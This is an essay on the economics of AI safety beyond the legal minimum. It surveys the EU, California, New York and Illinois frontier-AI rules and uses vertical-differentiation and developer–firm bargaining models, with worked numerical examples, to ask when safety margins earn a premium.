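# Do Markets Reward AI Safety Beyond What Regulation Requires?

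## The legal minimum and what counts as safety beyond it

AI safety laws set a minimum that a company must meet to sell an advanced AI system. It must publish certain documents, assess certain risks and report certain accidents. Some developers do more than the law requires, such as testing for longer, building stronger safeguards or turning some customers away. These measures cost money, and a company in a competitive market can keep paying for them only if it recovers the money or its owners accept the loss.

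Suppose two rival companies each sell an AI agent that reads email, writes code and pays invoices for business customers. Both companies comply with the law. One then spends four more months making its agent less likely to pay a wrong invoice and much harder to trick into explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A purchasing manager who compares the two agents sees similar demonstrations and two statements of compliance. Will the manager pay more for the safer agent, and if so, for which improvement?

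The *regulatory floor* is the least that the law requires of an AI product or its developer before and during sale. A *safety margin* is safety work or safety performance beyond that floor. (The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a different meaning in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, where a safety margin is the allowance a developer leaves in a risk estimate for gaps in its testing and ways around its safeguards.) *Buyer-protecting safety*, such as fewer wrong payments, prevents harm to the customer, while *third-party safety*, such as resistance to the pathogen request, prevents harm to people outside the sale. Customers have a selfish reason to pay for the first but much less reason to pay for the second, which economists would call a market failure. A *safety premium* is the extra price a product earns because of its safety margin when its other qualities are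 held equal, a condition that is hard to satisfy in practice.

### The floor in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the current laws. It regulates general-purpose models, the large models that underlie chatbots and agents. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2025 as the start of these developers' duties and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Since enforcement began, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines.

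Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the duties of these models' developers. They must keep technical documentation, give information to downstream firms (businesses that build their own products on the model), adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" (the most capable models, whose failures could spread widely) must also run evaluations that include adversarial testing, assess and mitigate those risks, deal with and report serious incidents, and maintain an "adequate level" of cybersecurity.

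The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and older descriptions still give that date, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It was published on 24 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Commission's timeline now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

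In the United States, the states set the legal minimum. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The enacted text (GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

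New York's RAISE Act takes effect in a few weeks, on 1 January 2027, and developers already know what it will require. The final text from the New York State Senate closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's point-by-point comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, finds the framework and transparency-report duties identical. New York adds a shorter deadline for incident reports and a registration requirement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November.

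| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers with a model above 10^26 training operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
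| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The gap between the fines is larger than it appears in the table. A developer with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum European fine of €300 million, or 3% of turnover. For a company at California's revenue threshold, the state's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

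In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law, and it is the only one that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. It also argues that the three states have set a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere.

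No binding federal standard backs up these state laws, and federal policy has so far sought to limit them. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A bipartisan proposal for federally licensed auditors, the "Great American AI Act", was still a discussion draft when DLA Piper (2026) wrote about it in July. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so the legal minimum in the US could fall as well as rise.

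### A floor without a unit

Most of these duties cover what a developer must disclose and what procedures it must follow, and few set how safe the product has to be. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, but the developer chooses those thresholds. Companies are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice.

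European law goes further because it requires developers of the riskiest models to mitigate the risks they find, but it too leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Most of the detail is in the code of practice, which developers may follow to show that they comply. In Commitment 4, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to specify their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and to decide on release accordingly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the criteria must be measurable and fixed in advance, so a developer cannot relax them when a launch date approaches. This limits developers' discretion, but a cautious developer and a bold one can still set very different limits and both satisfy the code.

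New York's law originally came closer to an outcome standard. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. Maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But the law set no numerical limit on the risk, so a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, probably after something had gone wrong. The amendment replaced these provisions with the disclosure duties. California's SB 53 similarly followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025).

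Some rules forbid an outcome outright. The EU, for example, has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026. Most other hazards have no minimum standard that every product must meet, and so no agreed unit for comparing how far products exceed one. An AI developer can report months of testing or the share of attacks its safeguards blocked, but unlike a car maker reporting stopping distances, it chooses how long to test and which attacks to include.

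The state laws also make a company's own promises enforceable. Suppose one developer's framework promises ninety days of outside testing before each release and a rival's promises ten. If the first developer releases a model after sixty days of testing, it breaks the law, while the rival does not break it by releasing after ten. The first developer can avoid this by weakening its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. It therefore makes more sense to measure a safety margin from what the law requires of every comparable developer than from what each has promised. Comparable developers must also be similar in size, because the requirements depend on revenue. California requires a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue to publish seven basic facts about its model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but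 not a risk assessment. Publishing a risk assessment is therefore a safety margin for that developer, but a legal requirement for one with $600 million in revenue.

The line between required and voluntary safety also shifts over time. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and then made frameworks compulsory. Independent audits are voluntary everywhere in the country today but will be required in Illinois in 2028. New York's governor has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A developer that invests early may therefore stand out for its extra safety for only a year or two, though it does get a head start on compliance.

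The state laws are also almost entirely about the safety of third parties rather than buyers. California and New York define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than a billion dollars of damage, through weapons assistance, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's escape from control. Neither law covers an agent that pays the wrong invoice. The buyer must rely on contracts, general consumer and liability law, and the seller's wish to keep a customer for protection against that kind of failure.

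### Four kinds of safety margin

Safety margins come in at least four kinds, and they differ in who gains and who pays.

Greater reliability is the simplest kind of safety beyond the legal minimum. An agent that sends fewer payments to the wrong account, or leaks fewer confidential files, spares its own customer a loss. The developer pays for the engineering, and the customer may have to accept a slower agent if it runs extra checks. Reliability overlaps with ordinary quality, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is a better model. It counts as safety only when it prevents failures that harm the buyer, such as a deleted database, rather than ones that merely disappoint, such as a dull marketing slogan.

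Stronger misuse safeguards mostly benefit people who don't use the product. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons protects the general public, but the developer pays to build and run it, and it sometimes blocks legitimate requests. A vaccine researcher might ask a proper question and get a refusal or a diluted answer. This problem, called *over-refusal*, means the safeguard can make the product worse for the customers who are supposed to fund it. Some misuse safeguards also protect the customer, such as one that stops outsiders from hijacking a bank's customer-service agent.

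Who benefits from longer testing or a delayed release depends on what the testing finds. Customers benefit if four extra months reveal a flaw that corrupts their records, while the public benefits if they reveal a way to extract instructions for making a nerve agent. Either way, the developer loses months of sales in a market where products quickly become outdated, and customers go without the new model or buy a competitor's.

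The last kind is refusing certain uses, as when a developer will not license its model for mass surveillance at any price. California requires developers to disclose any general restrictions on use but does not require them to have any. The refusal benefits people who would have been surveilled, while the developer loses the whole contract. How much those people benefit depends on the competition, because the refusal changes little for them if a rival with a similar model takes the contract.

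### Three forms of reward

A safety margin could repay its developer in three ways that an outsider might observe: a higher price, more customers, or a lower cost of insurance and liability. For small changes, the yearly gain is roughly

extra profit ≈ (Δp × q) + (m × Δq) + ΔL − C

where Δp is the safety premium, q the number of customers, m the profit on each customer, Δq the customers gained, ΔL the saving on insurance and legal claims, and C the yearly cost of the safety margin. Take a made-up developer with a million subscribers, a profit of $120 a year on each, and a safety margin that costs $12 million a year. It breaks even if it can charge everyone one dollar more a month without losing any of them. It also breaks even if it attracts 100,000 more subscribers at the old price, or if its premiums and expected legal costs fall by $12 million. Over-refusal enters with a minus sign: should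 the new safeguards drive away 50,000 subscribers, the developer has another $6 million to find.

None of these can be inferred from a company's results alone. If the safer of the two agents outsells its rival two to one, it may be because it also writes better code. Commercial success can also lead to more safety work, because a company that is already rich can afford a large safety team. Or the company may have specialised early in hospitals and banks, which would have bought from it anyway for its contract terms and technical support. Likewise, a careful developer's bankruptcy doesn't prove that safety loses money. Showing that safety itself earned the reward requires cases where the safety margin changed and little else did, or comparisons that adjust for the other differences between products. Even then, savings on liability are the hardest to detect, because they consist largely of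 accidents and lawsuits that never happened.

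## How competition above a minimum standard sets the price of extra safety

The purchasing manager's two AI agents both comply with the law, but one is safer. Nearly every buyer would choose the safer one at equal prices, though a hospital might pay a lot extra for it and a student almost nothing. Economists call such products *vertically differentiated*, meaning that buyers agree on which is better but not on how much the improvement is worth.

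The standard model comes from Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978). Each buyer has a taste for quality, t, and gains t × s − p from a product of quality s at price p. If any company can enter the market and make a product of any quality, competition pushes the price of each version down to the cost of supplying it. The safer version still sells for more, but the difference only covers its extra cost, so its maker earns no more profit than anyone else.

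A monopolist would charge more and would also lower the quality of its cheaper version. Making that version slightly worse loses the monopolist very little profit from the people who buy it, and lets it raise the price for everyone who buys the better version, because switching to the cheaper one is now less attractive. An AI developer with no close rival could do this by offering its best checks against wrong payments only on its most expensive plan. The regulatory minimum limits how bad the cheap plan can get.

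### Two sellers and a floor

With a few large developers, the AI market lies between these two cases. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models companies that decide whether to enter a market, then choose their quality, and then set prices. If two companies choose the same quality, they undercut each other until the price falls to cost. So one chooses the highest quality possible and the other chooses a lower one, even though quality costs nothing to produce in this model. Both make a profit, and the company with the better product earns more. A developer may therefore stop at the legal minimum to avoid a price war, rather than because it is careless or short of money.

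A small example shows what happens to the premium. It uses the price formulas in Lutz's *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (2005), a later model of the same kind. Buyers' tastes run evenly from 0 to 1. One seller offers an agent with safety sL, exactly at the regulatory floor, and the other offers a higher level, sH. Serving one more customer costs neither of them anything. A buyer is indifferent between the two agents when the extra safety is worth exactly the extra price, which happens at the taste

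t* = (pH − pL) / (sH − sL)

Buyers with a taste above t* choose the safer agent. Those below it choose the compliant one, except for people with a taste below pL / sL, who buy neither. Each seller sets the price that earns it the most given the other's price, and the result is

pH = 2sH(sH − sL) / (4sH − sL)

pL = sL(sH − sL) / (4sH − sL)

If the floor is 1 and the safer agent's level is 1.5, the safer agent costs 0.30 and the compliant one 0.10, so the safety premium is 0.20. If one unit of money is $100 a month, those prices are $30 and $10 a month. The safer agent sells to 60% of buyers and the compliant one to 30%, while the other 10% buy nothing.

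The premium depends on the buyer who is undecided between the two agents. That buyer's taste for safety is 0.4, so the extra half unit of safety is worth 0.20 to them. People who choose the safer agent have an average taste of 0.7 and would have paid an average of 0.35, but competition keeps the premium at 0.20. Surveying these customers about the value they place on the extra safety could therefore produce a figure well above what a developer can charge for it.

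If the law raises the floor to 1.25 and the safer seller stays at 1.5, the prices fall to about 0.158 and 0.066, and the premium drops from 0.20 to about 0.09. The safer agent is as safe as before and slightly more people buy it, but its revenue falls from 0.18 to 0.10. The law now requires half of its former safety margin, and the two agents are so alike that both sellers must cut prices to keep customers. If the floor reaches 1.5, both prices fall to the cost of serving a customer, which is zero here.

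### How far above the floor it pays to go

A safer seller may respond to a new minimum standard by improving its product, even if it already meets the standard. Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) models companies that pay a one-off cost for quality and then compete on price. It shows that when a standard forces low-quality sellers to improve, high-quality sellers raise their own quality to keep their products distinct.

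The mathematics of the example shows why. Differentiating the safer seller's revenue gives the extra revenue from a little more safety:

4sH(4sH² − 3sHsL + 2sL²) / (4sH − sL)³

The extra revenue per unit of safety is 0.44 when the two agents are equally safe and 0.31 when the seller's safety level is 1.5 and its rival's is 1. It falls towards 0.25 as the lead grows very large. The seller maximises profit by adding safety until a little more costs as much as it brings in. If even the first step above the minimum standard costs more than 0.44 per unit, no margin is profitable. These figures are for a market of size one. A market with ten times as many buyers brings in ten times the revenue, but the cost of a testing programme or a better training method stays roughly the same, so large markets can support larger safety margins.

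When the floor rises to 1.25, the extra revenue from going beyond 1.5 rises from 0.31 to 0.36 per unit of safety, so a seller at 1.5 gains by moving up, by an amount that depends on costs. In the table, total spending on safety is assumed to be 0.104 × s², a rate invented to make 1.5 the best choice under the original floor. The table counts only spending beyond the floor and treats the cost of compliance as already spent by both sellers.

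| | Floor at 1, safer agent at 1.5 | Floor at 1.25, safer agent still at 1.5 | Floor at 1.25, safer agent moves to about 1.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of safer agent | 0.30 | 0.158 | 0.237 |
| Price of compliant agent | 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.091 |
| Safety premium | 0.20 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Safer seller's revenue | 0.18 | 0.100 | 0.147 |
| Cost of going beyond the floor | 0.13 | 0.072 | 0.115 |
| Revenue minus that cost | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.032 |

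The seller wins back about half of the lost premium by moving up. But it moves up by only about 0.13 when the floor rises by 0.25, because each further step costs more than the last. Lutz also finds that whenever costs rise in this way, the better seller responds to a higher floor by moving up less than the floor has risen. Safety increases across the market, while the safety margin and the profit on it shrink. Ronnen concludes that every consumer gains, and that the case for a minimum standard is even stronger for safety products, because they also benefit people other than the buyer.

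The claim that a higher minimum standard leads the top seller to raise its quality is most secure for two companies competing on price, and much weaker elsewhere. With three sellers, the effect can reverse. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino 2006) describes a 1998 model by Scarpa in which a higher standard makes price competition so fierce that the top seller saves money by lowering its quality. In Pezzino's own model, companies choose how much to supply and the market sets the price, which makes competition gentler. The top seller then does raise its quality, but only by about 1% of the rise in the standard. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti 2000) studies two companies competing in this way and finds that even a mild standard lowers total welfare.

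A higher floor can also drive a seller out. In the example, the compliant seller's revenue starts at only 0.03 and falls to about 0.02 if the floor rises and its rival doesn't change its safety level. If compliance cost more than that, the seller would do better to leave the market. Lutz considers a case where one company's safety costs are 50% higher than the other's. If the floor is set at about twice the lower of the two original quality levels, only the company with lower costs stays in the market, and it then chooses a level almost three times the floor. An outside observer would see a large safety margin and a healthy profit, but the profit would come from having no competitor.

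### Costs that rise with every customer

A developer that has built a good software product can copy it for almost nothing and can also sell a version with some features switched off. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) adapts Mussa and Rosen's model to such goods. When several companies compete in the adapted model, the price of any quality that at least two of them can supply falls to zero. Only the company with the best product earns anything, and only on the quality that no rival can match.

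With the example's numbers, a compliant agent would then be free and the safer one would sell for 0.25 to half of all buyers. The premium rises from 0.20 to 0.25, but the safer seller's revenue falls from 0.18 to 0.125 because it can no longer charge for the safety its rival also provides. A large premium is therefore poor evidence that safety is profitable. Dall'Ara and Sartori also find that when several companies invest, the best product on the market is worse than a monopolist's would have been, because each company risks paying for quality that a rival then matches.

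Longer testing before release is a one-off cost, but a second model that checks every answer uses computing power each time someone asks a question. Lehmann-Grube's *Strategic Choice of Quality When Quality is Costly* (1997) proves that when there are two sellers and the one-off cost of quality rises ever more steeply, the higher-quality seller always earns more. Kuhn's *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (2007) shows that this can reverse when higher quality makes each unit more expensive to supply. In Kuhn's model, all buyers also get the same basic benefit from either product. As that benefit grows relative to what people will pay for quality, the lower-quality seller takes the lead in market share and then in profit.

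Kuhn's set-up resembles AI agents more closely than the simple example does, since people buy an agent mainly because it does useful work. If both agents are useful enough that everybody buys one, the compliant seller in the example earns more than the safer one once the extra safety costs more than 0.25 per customer, which is what the average buyer thinks it is worth. Neither seller earns anything extra from the usefulness, because both agents have it and competition removes its value from the price.

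### What buyers see, value and lose

These results all assume that buyers can tell which agent is safer. If they can't, they treat the two as equal, and the safer seller earns nothing extra for what it spent on safety. In 1979 Leland showed that quality tends to deteriorate in markets where buyers cannot observe it, and that a minimum standard raises welfare in some of these markets. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agrees that the problem is general but finds that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having.

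The models also assume that the buyer receives the benefit, which is true of buyer-protecting safety but much less so of third-party safety. Suppose the safer agent is again half a unit safer, but four-fifths of the benefit goes to people outside the sale. Buyers then compare a level of 1.1 with a level of 1. The premium falls from 0.20 to 0.035 and the safer seller's revenue from 0.18 to 0.04, though the safety work costs just as much. Both fall this far because buyers now see two nearly identical products, so the sellers compete almost entirely on price.

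Some buyers do care about outsiders. Arora and Gangopadhyay argued in 1995 that environmentally concerned consumers reward companies with their business for polluting less than the law allows. In the model, such concern makes buyers value third-party safety, which they would otherwise ignore. But the concern has to be fairly strong to change the result. Buyers would see the full half-unit difference in the last example only if they valued a stranger's safety as highly as their own.

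Finally, the models assume that more safety never makes a product less useful, but over-refusal can do exactly that. Suppose blocked and diluted answers make the safer agent worth 0.10 less to every user. The best prices become 0.26 for the safer agent and 0.12 for the compliant one, which cuts the premium to 0.14 and the safer agent's share of buyers from 60% to 52%. The compliant seller can charge more than before and still gain customers without changing its product. If the loss in usefulness exceeds about 0.33, the safer agent has to sell for less than its rival.

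In practice the loss varies between buyers. A payroll company never asks about viruses, so a filter on biology questions doesn't affect it. A vaccine researcher with a taste of 0.6 values the extra safety at 0.30 and pays 0.20 for it, which leaves a gain of 0.10. If the filter blocks questions worth more than 0.10 to her work, the compliant agent is the better product for her. Buyers then disagree about which agent is better, which also weakens the argument that a higher minimum standard leads higher-quality sellers to improve further. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* examines two products that differ in kind as well as in quality, and in that case the higher-quality seller responds to a higher minimum by lowering its quality.

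The outcome is worst for a safeguard that protects only outsiders and also gets in users' way. Suppose two agents are otherwise identical, each at a level of 1, and the safeguard reduces the product's value to every user by 0.10. The rival without it can charge just under 0.10 and sell to 90% of buyers, while the developer with the safeguard sells nothing at any price above zero. Real products differ in many other ways, so a developer with a better model could keep most of its customers, but it would pay for the safeguard out of profits earned from something else.

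### Exceeding today's rules to influence tomorrow's

A company may also exceed the legal minimum to prevent a stricter law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that the public has to spend time and money to get a new regulation passed. Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost $30 million. If companies voluntarily provide $75 million of the benefit, the law would add only $25 million, which is less than the cost of the campaign. The companies have then paid for most of the safety but avoided the last part, which is often the most expensive.

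Maxwell and colleagues support this with data on releases of toxic chemicals. They measure the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and find that companies cut their releases when the threat increased. The measure is imperfect because members of these groups are also customers, employees and neighbours who can put pressure on a company directly. But the finding suggests that some voluntary safety benefits companies even when no buyer notices it.

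This reward is a cost that the company and its competitors all avoid, rather than a higher price or extra customers. A small developer gains from a larger one's good behaviour without contributing anything, so the motive should be strongest for companies big enough to affect what legislators think of the whole industry.

Early action by companies can also change what a law requires. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, show that if the higher-quality of two companies commits to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and welfare falls. A likely reason is that a strict standard achieves less when the leader has already fixed its quality and will not raise it in response. They warn in particular about long delays between the decision to regulate and the rules taking effect. The EU's sixteen-month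 postponement of its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems is such a delay, but it can weaken the rules in this way only if their details are still open.

Voluntary safety work by AI developers has not prevented regulation, but it may have shaped it, since California and New York made the developers' own frameworks compulsory instead of setting limits on risk. This fits the prediction of Lutz and colleagues, but it could also have a simpler explanation, since stricter bills had run into political opposition in both states. A more cynical possibility is that companies lobby for bad rules and then profit from being "good citizens" under them, as happens in some cases of de Bettignies and Robinson's model.

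Whether a safety leader should want a higher floor depends on whom its extra safety protects. If it protects buyers, a higher floor reduces the premium the leader can charge, as in the table, so the leader has a selfish reason to oppose it unless it expects the floor to drive rivals out. Leland's result that an industry setting its own standard is likely to set it too high is consistent with that exception. If the extra safety protects third parties, the leader can gain from a higher floor. A developer determined to keep an unpopular safeguard loses customers to rivals without one, and a law requiring the safeguard of everyone removes the rivals' advantage.

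## How the value of a safer model reaches its developer

The purchasing manager in the earlier examples bought an AI agent directly from its developer. Many people instead use AI through a downstream firm, such as a travel agency whose chatbot runs on a large developer's model. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses customers or pays a fine, but the developer may lose nothing.

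The developer can still profit from preventing that mistake, because a safer model saves the agency money and the agency will pay something for the saving. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) calculates this payment for one developer that supplies several competing firms, and uses the travel agency as an example. The paper is a mathematical model with no data, so it can show the direction of the incentives but not their strength.

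### From an accident to an access fee

The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model. It then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product, perhaps using records of its customers' questions. Finally, the firms compete by choosing how much to sell. At every step, the companies anticipate how the later steps will go.

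A firm's cost of serving one customer is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the rest is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. The firm's own safety data is k and the developer's is n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data helps less with a particular task than the firm's own. The coefficient b sets how expensive accidents are, and β sets how quickly they become rarer as the data grows. If β is 1, doubling the total halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy bases the formula's shape on research into how models' errors shrink with more training data.

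A firm adds safety data until one more unit costs as much as it saves, which gives it a target:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the price of a unit of safety data, and A is the profit the firm loses when its cost per customer rises by one. The firm counts the developer's contribution towards the target and supplies the rest itself:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Suppose β is 1 and bA/λ is 100, so the target is 10 units. If the developer's training is worth 4 units to each firm, each firm adds 6. Suppose also that a unit of safety data costs $100,000. With only the developer's 4 units, accidents would cost a firm $2.5 million. Adding 6 units costs $600,000 and cuts accident costs to $1 million. The firm stops at ten units because an eleventh would save only $91,000, less than the $100,000 it costs.

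The firm and the developer then split the remaining value through the fee. Suppose the model would save the firm $4 million if it never caused an accident. After accidents and safety work, $2.4 million remains, and a developer with equal bargaining power gets half of it, $1.2 million, plus the cost of running the model. Without the extra safety training, the model would have had a baseline worth 1 unit. The firm would have had to add 9 units instead of 6, and the developer's half would have been $1.05 million. The safety premium is therefore $150,000 per firm, half of what the firm saves on safety work.

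With sixteen such firms, the developer earns $2.4 million from its safety training. If ρ is 1/2, it needs 16 units of general data to give each firm the equivalent of 4. It already has one and buys fifteen more for $1.5 million, at the same price per unit. Its profit is $900,000. Raising its contribution to each firm from 4 to 5 would cost another $900,000 and bring in only $800,000 more.

The finished chatbot is equally safe with or without the developer's extra training, because each firm brings it up to 10 either way. The firms are therefore paying for less work rather than fewer accidents. As a result, in Tsoy's formulas, the developer's investment doesn't depend on how much accidents cost, as long as firms are topping up its training. If accidents became twice as expensive, the target would rise to about 14, the firms would add 10, and the developer would still supply 4.

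The developer does more safety work when it has more customers, because one training run serves them all. With forty firms of the same kind it would supply all 10 units, and with sixty about 11.5. Its work makes the product safer than the firms would have made it themselves only when there are sixty.

These figures assume that the developer charges a fixed subscription on top of running costs. If it instead charges its markup per token (the small piece of text by which developers measure use), each sale costs the firm more, so the firm sells less and there is less profit to share. Tsoy finds that developers invest more in safety, and earn more, under subscriptions.

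### Too much from the firms, too little from the developer

When a travel agency cuts its accident costs, it can lower its prices and take customers from other agencies. The agency gains from this but the industry as a whole mostly does not, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to a market in which the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable.

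| Safety level | Sixteen firms | Two firms in the same market |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own target | 10 | 17.9 |
| Best for the industry's joint profit | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| Best for the industry and its customers together | 9.4 | 20.5 |

Sixteen rivals overshoot the joint-profit level by a lot and the level that also counts their customers' gains by a little. But their target is well below that of two firms in the same market, since each has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. Competition gives firms a reason to outdo each other on safety while leaving them less money to do it with. (None of these levels counts the harm that accidents do to people the firms never compensate.)

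The developer has the opposite problem and supplies too few units. Given that sixteen competing firms will insist on 10 units, the industry would earn most if the developer supplied 8 of them. Supplying 8 instead of 4 would cost the developer $4.8 million and save the firms $6.4 million, but it would recover only half of that saving through fees and so lose $1.6 million. The firms would be better off sharing the full cost, but each negotiates alone after the developer has spent the money, and has no reason to offer more than its usual half. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Tsoy suggests a subsidy to the developer, financed partly by a tax on the companies that benefit.

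Tsoy makes several assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable. All the firms are identical. AI lowers their costs only modestly, so no firm can use it to drive the others out. This assumption fits travel agencies better than industries that AI is transforming. Everyone knows how safe the AI model is, and extra safety data never makes it less useful, so the analysis leaves out over-refusal. The analysis covers only everyday errors that become steadily rarer with training. It excludes catastrophic risks, which provide no record of frequent small failures to learn from.

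### When a floor shifts the work

In the worked case, a regulatory floor of 8 on the finished product changes nothing because the firms already reach a safety level of 10, which is 2 above the floor. With a floor of 12, the developer stays at 4 and each firm adds 8, so the product meets the floor with no margin.

| Rule | Developer supplies | Each firm adds | Safety of the product | Each firm's cost of accidents and safety work |
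|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a floor of 8 on the product | 4 | 6 | 10 | $1.6 million |
| Floor of 12 on the product | 4 | 8 | 12 | $1.63 million |
| Developer must supply 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 | $1.4 million |

The higher floor costs each firm only about $33,000, because the firms were already close to it. A much stricter floor could lead them to stop using the model.

If a rule makes the developer supply 6 units of safety, the product is exactly as safe as before, because the firms cut their own safety work by as much as the developer adds. The rule saves $1.2 million overall, since the developer spends $2 million more and the firms together save $3.2 million. But the developer recovers only $1.6 million of the firms' savings through fees, so it would not have supplied 6 units voluntarily.

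In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a minimum safety requirement set slightly below a product's current level of safety can make the product less safe. Their main model has one developer and one downstream firm, which share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the developer supplies 0.25 units of safety and the firm adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each makes a profit of about 0.19.

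Now suppose the law requires the firm, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can do nothing and let the firm supply all 0.49, because the firm still makes a tiny profit and would rather comply than leave the market. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the firm's drops to about 0.005. When the two companies split revenue equally, the paper's formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety to that floor, a drop of up to a quarter. In the paper's own worked example, the companies renegotiate the split once they know the floor. Safety again falls to 0.49, the developer's share of revenue rises to 88%, and the firm makes no profit.

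Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The main difference is how a firm responds when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, firms make up the whole shortfall with or without regulation, so a weak floor gives the developer no new way to shift work onto them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated firm adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer does. Without the floor, a developer that did nothing would share the revenue of a much worse product, and the floor removes that penalty.

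Which model fits better probably depends on the safeguard. A travel agency can train its chatbot fairly cheaply to avoid legal advice. Replacing a developer's defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent would be much harder, so the warning about weak floors matters more for safeguards like that.

Laufer and colleagues also find that well-placed floors can benefit everyone. If the law requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The companies couldn't reach this outcome with a promise, because once the developer had done its part, the firm would profit by adding less safety than it had agreed. The law lets the developer rely on the firm to do its part. The extra safety raises profits only because it is compulsory, and the finished product is no safer than the law requires.

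### Rival developers and free models

In an appendix, Tsoy extends the model to include rival developers. A firm that can threaten to switch negotiates a lower fee, but the developer's best level of safety investment stays the same. This is because the threat lowers the fee without changing how much an extra unit of safety adds to it. The result holds only if switching is costly. If switching were free, the developers would undercut one another until they earned nothing.

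Suppose a free open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt, matches the developer's model in everything except the extra safety training. A firm using the free model would add 9 units of safety data instead of 6, so the paid model is worth $300,000 more to that firm. With equal bargaining power, the firm and the developer split this difference. The developer's fee above running costs falls from $1.2 million to $150,000, and the whole $150,000 is a safety premium. Sixteen firms would still pay a total of $2.4 million for safety training that cost $1.5 million. A developer that has lost its lead in capability could therefore still earn something from safety, until somebody releases a free model with equally good safety training.

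The result is less encouraging when users don't pay for safety at all. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established developer and a newcomer, each of which divides its training data between performance and safety. Users choose the model that performs better, so safety matters to a company only because a scandal would damage its reputation. The paper assumes that the public and regulators hold the established company to a stricter standard. The newcomer can therefore put more of its data into performance, so it needs less data to catch up.

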